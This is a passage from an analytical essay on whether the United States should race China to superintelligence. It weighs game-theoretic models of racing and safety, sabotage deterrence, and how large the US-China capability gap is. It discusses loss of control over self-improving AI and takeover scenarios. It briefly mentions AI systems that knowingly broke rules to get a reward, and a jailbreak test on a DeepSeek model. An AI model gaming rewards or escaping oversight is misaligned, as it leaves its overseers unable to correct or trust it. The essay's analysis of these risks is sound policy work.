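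Aschenbrenner did not think the American lead was safe. He ranked Chinese models with those of second-tier American laboratories at best, but China had built about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total, and it could steal American advances. In his view, someone could pass on the key algorithmic ideas in a one-hour call. A spy could also copy a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. If the model could do AI research, whoever stole the weights could run many copies of it as researchers.

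His greatest fear was that a Chinese victory might be permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police officers who could turn against them, but a ruler with an army of obedient machines would not face that risk.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, makes a similar case with newer evidence. It describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese government uses them for hacking and for repression on a scale that human enforcers could not manage. Anthropic wrote that acceleration "makes policy action more urgent," because the chance to secure a long lead might soon pass.

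The paper also explains how a lead in computing power could grow. A laboratory with more computing power can run more experiments, so it finds more ways to get better results from the same chips. As AI models do more of the research, computing power also provides research labor, which widens the lead further. Anthropic cited an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thought Chinese laboratories had stayed within several months of the frontier by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centers, and training their models on the outputs of better ones, a method called distillation. It said they used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs.

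Anthropic objected to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas Anthropic expected a continuing contest. This is a milder version of the first premise than Aschenbrenner's. A country that falls behind in a continuing contest may be able to recover, so a delay of a few months would matter less.

### Winning first and buying time

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic also wanted a lead for the sake of safety. Aschenbrenner thought the United States might have to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure it could trust its systems. It could "cash in" part of a two-year lead to do this, but would almost certainly keep going if its lead were only two months. Anthropic warned that in a close contest companies would release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

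People who want a lead over China only to win the race will use all of it to get further ahead, while people who want time for safety intend to give up some of it. The second group can consistently favor slowing down at home while denying chips to China, because slowing China also extends the lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. In May, Anthropic recommended tighter chip controls, measures against distillation, and exports of American AI, none of which requires American laboratories to train new models faster.

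An opinion piece in The Daily Wire attacked the May paper from the "win first" side. Its author accepted that the geopolitical risks were real but accused Anthropic of using them to justify testing mandates and reporting requirements that would protect its market position. Whether or not the accusation is fair, the piece shows that two people can agree about the danger from China and want opposite things from American regulators.

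In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that anyone would actually spend the lead on safety. They warn of three dangers in a race: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a US government that sees a safety regime as an important goal, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Aschenbrenner also expected the United States, once its victory was certain, to offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before then or refuse the terms.

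Companies would also find it hard to use a lead over China to slow down. Anthropic's willingness to slow down depended on other leading developers doing the same, and several of them are American. A two-year lead over China is little help to a company if its closest competitor is a California company two months behind. Washington could solve this by ordering all American developers to slow down together, and it would be more willing to do so if China were far behind. The plan would then need a domestic pacing rule as well as a lead, and people who only want to win first oppose such rules.

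### Whether self-improvement protects a lead

The first premise is true only if AI improves itself fast enough for a lead of months to matter and the follower cannot copy the results.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* offers rough guesses about what would happen if AI fully automated AI research. It gives a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If three years of progress took exactly one year, at a steady pace, a six-month lead would be worth a year and a half of progress at recent rates. If ten years of progress took one year, the same lead would be worth five years. Those are large advantages, although neither is close to the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's example. He could reply that military research would then speed up too,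 but new weapons would still have to be manufactured.

Self-improvement could also stall. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says it is unclear how much self-improvement would contribute to superintelligence. Laboratories may not be able to scale up their evaluations of new systems fast enough, or each round of improvement may require far more resources than the last. Making better chips also involves physical work that software cannot speed up at will.

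The more serious objection is that a lead can be copied. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), an article by a law professor at Peking University, cites figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This suggests that leads are short, but a gap in scores does not translate directly into months of lead, and a comparison of public models leaves out those that companies have not released. The figures also predate the acceleration of 2026.

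Self-improvement might even help the follower. Suppose an American company pays for three generations of models, each of which helps build the next. A rival that obtains only the third can use it to build a fourth, without having paid for the first two. The rival could steal the third model, or partly reproduce it by buying access and distilling the outputs. In the collection of papers *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote that frontier companies were far from ready to stop skilled government hackers.

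People who favor racing have good answers to some of this. A company can keep its best models for internal use, or sell only weaker versions. A thief also needs chips to run a stolen model, and Anthropic cited a study estimating that, with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. A follower that depends on copying would also slow down if the leader stopped producing new things to copy. In an illustrative model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. This slowdown is more useful to a leader that wants to pause than to one that wants to sprint, because a sprinting leader keeps giving the follower new things to copy.

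The first two premises are also in tension. If China can catch up through one successful theft, an American lead is not durable, and if the lead is durable, China is less likely to get there first. The premises are consistent only if the lead is fragile before the intelligence explosion and unassailable afterward. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly argues that if military capabilities improved gradually, other countries could build their own systems or intervene before the leader was out of reach. A decisive advantage would need a sudden leap, and it would have to undermine the nuclear weapons that protect a country from conquest.

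Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that gradual progress could be enough, but he later added a note admitting a big mistake in his argument. More recent work revives the idea with a different mechanism. A RAND report models how economic feedback can turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting one, as the leader deploys more AI and builds more hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which summarizes that kind of model, suggests that a leader might not have to win the race to the frontier, because winning in deployment and infrastructure could be enough. This is probably the best defense of the premise for anyone who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. But it makes power plants and chip factories more important than being first to automate AI research, so a sudden acceleration in research would no longer be much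 of a reason to hurry.

Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle to a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner imagined that sensors could find the quietest submarines and that millions of mouse-sized drones could disable an enemy's missiles. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming first strike reliable. The attacker could not test the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A superintelligence might find a way around such defenses, but a president who relied on it would risk nuclear retaliation against American cities if it had failed.

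### Whether the builder of an uncontrolled system wins

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want to race, and argue that these assumptions make racing a mistake. Suppose that superintelligence could defeat any country's armed forces. If its builders lost control of it, it could defeat their own country's. In that case, the United States would be no better off for having built it first.

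They also think loss of control is more likely if the assumption is true. For a system to be decisively ahead of every army and every other AI system as soon as it is finished, AI must be improving extremely fast. At that speed, methods that control one generation may fail on the next, and researchers would have little time to invent new ones. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) go further and expect that people will probably lose control of AI research if they let it run autonomously at full speed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

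Evidence that AI is accelerating therefore supports the argument's first premise but weakens its third. The faster AI improves, the more a given lead is worth, but the less time people have to check each system before it builds the next.

A defender of racing can reply that the third premise concerns only the danger that haste adds. If superintelligence is equally risky at any speed, slowing down gains nothing. The inference is valid, but the assumption of equal risk is hard to believe, because competition takes researchers and computing power away from work on control. Brundage gives some evidence that competition already affects testing. AI companies had sometimes held finished models for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testing typically lasted days or weeks. He attributed the change partly to more mature procedures and partly to competition.

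The better reply is that China might be even less careful, so a Chinese victory would bring its own risk of losing control. Anthropic reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When tested with a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. That large difference concerns how easily people can misuse a model, and is little evidence of whether engineers could control a system that improves itself. American developers have had trouble with that kind of control too. Rendall and colleagues describe AI systems that knowingly broke rules to get a reward, and cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

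Even so, a government might reasonably choose to race, as Katzke and Futerman show with an example. Suppose Washington believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States does not. If Washington considers Chinese dominance just as bad as losing control, it will build superintelligence, since 10% is less than 20%.

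The result depends heavily on the assumption that Chinese dominance would be just as bad as losing control of an AI system. Suppose instead that it would be only a fraction *d* as bad, and that a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. The expected harm is then 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*) for restraint and 0.1 for building. Even with the probabilities in the original example, people should therefore prefer restraint if they think Chinese dominance would be less than about 44% as bad as losing control, a catastrophe that threatens human survival.

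The value of *d* depends on the referent object. For someone protecting the United States as an independent power, dominance by China and extinction would both end what they want to protect, so *d* is close to 1. Someone protecting humanity would normally choose a much lower number. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending the human race with the first atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner could reply that a dictatorship nobody can ever overthrow is much worse than earlier ones. That reply has some force, but it relies on a prediction that superintelligence would make the dictatorship permanent.

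The probabilities also depend on what both governments do. A hurried program could raise the 10%, and a verified agreement could lower the 20%. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint to a race but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would do better by racing regardless of what the other did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

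Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement would collapse. He argues that Soviet and American arms control worked in the 1980s because each side still had thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain everything by running a secret program. This is a strong objection to a treaty without inspections, but it is weaker against one with inspections if, as Katzke and Futerman expect, a superintelligence project would need so much power and equipment that a country could hardly hide it.

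Even winning with full control is risky, because whoever commands a system that can defeat every foreign army, whether a company, a president or part of the security services, can probably also defeat domestic opponents. Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project would likely undermine the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend. People who favor racing can answer that American courts and elections offer at least some protection, while China has none. That is a reason to prefer an American project to a Chinese one, but courts and voters would find a project hardest to supervise if it ran in secret and at top speed.

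### Whether a sprint provokes sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the Manhattan Project for AI that the U.S.-China Commission proposed in 2024. From China's perspective, an American superintelligence would endanger everyone if the Americans lost control of it, and would leave China at their mercy if they kept control. China would therefore have good reason to stop the project before it finished.

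China would also have the means. Its spies could read researchers' messages, and its hackers could quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, China could openly attack a data center's cooling systems or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. An underground data center would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists and could delay superintelligence. The threat of attack also gives countries a reason to accept inspections, so that rivals do not attack ordinary commercial data centers by mistake.

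Katzke and Futerman present a related dilemma about espionage. China can keep up if it can steal the American project's research. Otherwise, it may fall behind and use force to stop the project. China might not use force if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be very close, with no time to spare for safety.

Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but are skeptical about these attacks. They think that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not work, and that neither country would readily bomb a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless research. Their doubts support the case for racing, at least for now. But they also think an attack would become more likely if one side's leading AI systems were evidently in an intelligence explosion. The same evidence could then lead Washington to speed up and Beijing to strike. Even Aschenbrenner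 expected the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous."

If sabotage is as easy as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, the United States could also disable a Chinese project, which makes it less important to outrun one. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose any attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, but they do not recommend a pause. They call a voluntary moratorium implausible because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and they support domestic chip production and the military use of AI.

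The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed on different grounds. In her contribution to the Kreps and colleagues collection, she argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, when governments may badly misjudge each other. Getting through it quickly might be safer, and AGI could then help leaders predict how a crisis would unfold. But she assumes that governments can observe one another's test results and the scale of their training, and a race gives them reasons to hide both. She also expected AGI to take 15 to 30 years to arrive. If it is much closer, the uncertain period will be short even if no one hurries.

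### Whether deregulation buys speed

Abiri examines the most common domestic version of the fourth premise, that the United States should remove AI safety rules to beat China. He thinks it rests on three false assumptions: that the resulting lead will last, that regulation significantly slows innovation, and that the speed gained makes the country safer overall. He argues that rules can reduce legal uncertainty and attract investment, and that powerful models without safeguards give hostile governments and terrorists new tools for propaganda, hacking and biological weapons.

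Abiri's evidence on innovation is only suggestive. He notes that much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental law, and findings about cleaner cars are a limited guide to AI, where the product changes every few months. The blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a more direct estimate. It puts the total effect of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1% to 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If that means a 2% delay, a two-year development program would finish about two weeks later.

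Those who want to win first can reply that small delays compound when each model helps build the next. A two-week delay would still be a small part of the several-month lead Anthropic described. They can also say that Chinese laboratories often publish their models' weights, so weak safeguards on those models would leave terrorists with tools whatever American law required. This limits what American rules can achieve, but they would still cover the most capable models for as long as American companies make them. The 1% to 2% estimate does not cover a long unilateral pause, which could use up the whole lead. The blog post points out that most people who want a pause want China to stop too.

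### Which premises carry the most weight

The argument can hold even if there is considerable doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and Rendall and colleagues say it does not appear to be. If a Chinese victory would be catastrophic, even a small chance of one is worth guarding against. If the fourth premise is false, and sprinting and deregulation do little to improve the odds, a modified version of the argument can still hold. The same fears would then lead to chip controls and better security at the laboratories, which widen the gap without making American development more hurried.

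The argument depends most on its first and third premises. Without a threshold beyond which nobody can catch up, a country that loses six months can make them up later. And if haste makes loss of control likely enough, there may be nothing to win. Both premises depend on how steeply AI would improve once it could do its own research. The argument requires improvement so fast that months are decisive, yet manageable enough that people in a hurry can keep control, which is possible but which nobody has shown.

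The 2026 measurements do not show that such a threshold is near. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic's models, 1.9 times their earlier rate, a six-month lead equals about eleven months of progress at the old pace, which is valuable but far from world domination. The figures strengthen the case for protecting model weights soon, because a stolen model is more valuable if it can do research. People who want to slow down have as much reason to support that protection as people who want to race, since a pause does little good if a less cautious developer can steal the most capable model and carry on.

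## How the same evidence can support opposite decisions

Acceleration makes a lead more valuable and haste more dangerous. People who revise their view of only one of these can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, depending on which one they revise. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to hurry its AI program. Hurrying improves its chance of beating a rival but adds to the risk of an accident, such as losing control of a system. The government should speed up if:

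(gain in chance of winning) × (loss if the rival wins) > (rise in accident risk) × (loss from an accident)

Suppose that hurrying adds 0.15 to the chance of winning and 0.05 to the risk of an accident, and that the rival's victory would do 40 units of harm and an accident 100. Hurrying is then slightly better, because it prevents 6 units of expected harm and adds 5.

Suppose there is news that AI is speeding up its own development. A defense official may conclude that a rival's lead would be harder to reverse, and raise the estimated loss from 40 to 60. A safety researcher may conclude that haste has become more dangerous, and raise the estimate of added accident risk from 0.05 to 0.10. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports the researcher's view, arguing that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

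| Response to the news | For speed | Against speed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 × 40 = 6 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | Speed up |
| Losing looks worse | 0.15 × 60 = 9 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | Speed up |
| Haste looks more dangerous | 0.15 × 40 = 6 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | Slow down |
| Both of these changes | 0.15 × 60 = 9 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | Slow down |
| Both sides double | 12 | 10 | Speed up |

The official and the researcher have both read the news correctly, but each has left out half of it. With these numbers, the news reverses the decision only if the factor by which it strengthens the case against speed is more than 1.2 times the factor by which it strengthens the case for speed. So anyone who cites acceleration as a reason to hurry or to slow down has to say which case grew more.

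For a speaker whose referent object is the nation, and who considers defeat as bad as an accident, the case for speed is 0.15 × 100 = 15, and even the doubled accident risk would not outweigh it. But if the rival's copying cut the gain from hurrying from 0.15 to 0.12, the original decision would be reversed.

This rule takes the rival's behavior as fixed. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, lets both countries choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each scores 0. A country that builds alone gains *W* if its system is safe and loses *D* if the system causes a catastrophe, which happens with probability *p*. It has no reason to break a mutual pause if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or:

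*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to make the pause stable. The formula does not include the loss from a rival's victory. That loss matters only when a country expects the other to build, and then building is the better choice at any risk short of certainty. The official who raised the loss from 40 to 60 therefore has a reason to fear being cheated, but no reason to break a pause that the rival is keeping. The main difficulty is verifying that the rival is keeping it.

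### How a close race reduces safety

Each competitor also chooses how careful to be, depending on who is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s*. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

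A team scores 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a working system, it scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's system works with probability *s*. To overtake, the follower must give up enough safety to cancel the lead, which leaves it with a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Since winning with a working system is worth 1, that is also its expected payoff. The follower will therefore overtake if:

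*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader can keep its place only if its safety is no higher than its lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 1 when enmity is 0.2, 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, and 0.2 when enmity is 1. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 60% to 80%, although the technology and the lead stay the same.

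The leader can't be more careful because the follower would then gain by overtaking it. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The follower's expected value is 0.3 if it stands aside and almost 0.4 if it overtakes, so it overtakes. At a safety level of 0.4, the expected value is 0.2 either way, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking.

The formula supports people who want a lead over China to gain time for safety, because a larger lead does allow more caution. But if acceleration doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and the rhetoric around it doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety would stay at 0.4. The model also can't show whether racing for the lead was worth the risk, because it assigns capabilities at the start.

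Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race respond to their rivals in this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers who chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a higher immediate payoff, but they added to the player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, or when they were behind.

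The researchers had not planned to test those last two patterns, and the setback hurt only the player who suffered it, unlike a disaster that everyone shares. Still, the experiment suggests that telling competitors about a higher accident risk may change their behavior less than the calculation implies.

### When more information is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

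| | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *µ* = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. Such a team has an even chance of being ahead, and if it is ahead, cutting safety only adds danger to a race it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close contests, because a leader with a rival just behind it has to cut safety to stay ahead. Whether publishing capabilities is worse than keeping them private depends on the enmity between teams and how much their capabilities vary.

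Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to the state of ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that measure their own acceleration have largely left that state. The practical choice now is whether to keep that knowledge private or make it public.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached a more favorable view of public knowledge by adding luck. In their model, the better performer is only more likely to win. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the scores of two states (capability minus safety), the first state wins with probability:

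1/(1 + *e*^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and *m* is decisiveness, meaning how reliably the better score wins. Suppose two states have equal scores and one cuts its safety by 0.1. If *m* is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52%. If *m* is 10, it rises to 73%, so cutting safety is much more tempting. As *m* grows without limit, luck stops mattering and the leader's safety becomes Δ/*e* again, where *e* is enmity. Armstrong and colleagues' model is therefore a special case of this one.

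Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness (*m*) is high. In their main numerical example, private knowledge becomes safer at *m* = 6. Public knowledge can show two states that they are far apart, which leads the weaker one to stop gambling, or that they are close, which leads both to cut corners. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more, so cutting corners gains little and the calming effect of a known gap is stronger.

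Their historical cases illustrate both effects. During the missile gap of the late 1950s, Americans who wrongly believed they were behind rushed to build missiles, and by 1961 they had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate public figures might have prevented this. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close contest, and the United States sped up a satellite program it had not treated as urgent. These cases show that the mechanism is possible, but they are weak evidence for the model's predictions about safety, because the missile race was partly about numbers of weapons and an early satellite could not have caused a disaster for everyone.

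Evidence that AI is accelerating also affects how decisive governments think a small lead would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states that expect rapid progress probably also think small advantages will settle the race, which gives them more reason to cut corners. They warned that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could add to the danger. In 2023 they supported this with a survey in which experts put human-level AI decades away, an estimate that now looks far too slow. The warning still applies to exaggeration, such as presenting the sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss curve as a sevenfold speed-up of AI research. A government that believed this would think a small lead more decisive than the evidence supports.

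### What the models leave out

Both models fix each side's capability before the race begins, so neither allows for theft. Emery-Xu and colleagues list espionage among their omissions and cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that even security like that of wartime Los Alamos would let key ideas leak, which would keep rivals close and leave little time for safety work. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, with enmity at 0.5, a theft that cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.05 would reduce the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.1.

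Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead, so none would gain from racing. But those discoveries would also reach foreign competitors, who might not publish their own.

The models also cannot represent verification, because each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop for good at any time. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, as long as the danger comes to outweigh the gain from continuing. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops falls behind before its rival can respond.

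*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets the firms pause and resume. They race when the danger is low, but high enough danger rules out a permanent race. At levels in between, firms race if they expect a race and can sustain restraint if they expect restraint. Evidence that raises the estimated danger could therefore make restraint possible even if no firm becomes less selfish.

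Hidden progress makes such restraint harder to sustain. If two firms agree to develop at half speed and each can hide its newest models for six months, a firm that cheats can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. Inspections would reveal the cheating sooner. So knowing what a rival is doing can support restraint, even where knowing how capable the rival is would encourage cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but the firms in their analysis agree on how dangerous the technology is, and the two governments may not.

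Gan separates the danger of using a capable model, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause in training removes only the second danger, and its value depends on how much safety researchers learn in the meantime. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising safety research from 5% to 25% of each laboratory's computing power, without slowing the race, lowers this to about 54%. A common limit on capability research, which stretches the critical period from 18 months to 69, lowers it to about 4%. Though not forecasts, these figures show that doing more safety research and slowing down can have very different effects. According to work that Hatz reviews, safety research can even backfire if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

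Finally, both models treat enmity as fixed, although public statements can change it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects to reduce enmity, and by the same reasoning, hostile statements can increase it. They give every team the same enmity, but in the two-team derivation only the follower's enmity limits the leader's safety, because it determines how much the follower will risk to overtake. If the United States is ahead, how cautious it can be therefore depends on how much Chinese leaders fear an American victory. When President Trump promises unchallenged technological dominance, he gives them more reason to fear it. If their enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, an American lead of 0.2 would support only half as much safety as before.

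Less enmity would not remove every incentive to race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, firms race to build AGI even though they expect to be worse off if they achieve it. Companies could still compete in this way even if their governments trusted each other completely.

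## What China says and does, and how far there is a race

The case for going faster needs a rival that is also in a hurry. Americans who say that China is racing may mean any of four things:

1. China competes in AI.
2. China wants to lead the world in AI.
3. China is sprinting for AGI or superintelligence.
4. China would not slow down if others did.

The first claim is plainly true, and the second matches Beijing's published goals. There is little evidence for the third, and nobody has tested the fourth. Yet the most drastic proposals, such as a Manhattan Project for AGI or refusing to discuss any pause, depend mainly on the last two.

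### How far behind Chinese models are

In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world that month, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). American officials and executives had been reassured by a lead of six to 12 months over China, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggests that that lead may have collapsed. Other estimates of the gap range from almost nothing to most of a year.

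The smallest estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models come from test scores. Stanford University's AI Index, summarized in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), put the best models from each country 2.7% apart. It also counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, compared with the 61 and 15 that critics of the cold war narrative had cited two years earlier. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, the state newspaper China Daily was reporting a gap of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

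The gap looks larger when measured in time. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

Both kinds of estimate can be right. If one model scores 88 on a test and another scores 90.4, they are about 2.7% apart. But if American companies needed eight months to get from 88 to 90.4, the weaker model is also eight months behind. The percentage gap shrinks as models approach the top of a test, even when the delay stays the same. Estimates in months are imperfect too, because companies release models at irregular intervals. As the blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the estimate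 therefore depends on whether an analyst matches a Chinese model to the next better American model or the next worse one.

The gap also varies by skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports British and American government tests of the model's hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. The tests were preliminary and covered only hacking, but hacking matters a great deal to defense officials, and Kimi K3 was further behind in it than its overall ranking suggests.

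The gap may soon widen. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that in November the Commerce Department introduced a new rule and American AI companies cracked down on practices that Chinese developers had long relied on. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Although companies that want looser controls have a reason to predict the worst, the prediction is credible because Huawei, the Chinese industry's main domestic chip supplier, produces only a small fraction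 as much computing power as Nvidia.

### How Beijing made AI a security issue

The best evidence for the second claim is a plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, published in July 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and described AI as a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition.

*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argued that the central government was securitizing AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Even in a one-party state, Beijing needs their cooperation, because it relies on provinces and cities to carry out its plans and on private companies for much of the research. When it presents AI as a matter of national security, local officials know which of their many targets to put first. Zeng thought these groups were receptive because of China's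 historical anxieties about its technology, the regime's own security needs and growing tension with other great powers.

The theory fits China less neatly than the United States in one respect, because exceptional measures are hard to identify where few rules bind the government. An observer cannot look for a suspended law or a bypassed legislature, and Zeng uses the official language and its intended audience as evidence. In the literature that Heeks and He review, the central government leads this effort in China, while in the United States companies do much of it alongside security agencies.

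Zeng also expected the strategy to cause damage. Security language helps win people over at home, but it can push policy toward an inward-looking nationalism that hurts the AI industry and China's chances of leading it.

Since then, official statements have emphasized economic uses. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry, revive growth and cope with demographic change. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to journalist Yi-Ling Liu's Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The armed forces, by contrast, are preparing for what they call "intelligentized warfare." But most Chinese defense experts see serious obstacles and expect the United States to keep its lead in military AI, according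 to a study that Heeks and He cite.

Chinese officials also talk about safety more than they used to. In November 2023 China joined the United States and other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. A 2024 safety framework from a Chinese standards committee listed the risk that AI might one day seek power and try to take control from humans. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI, and in the same session called for self-reliance in chips and software.

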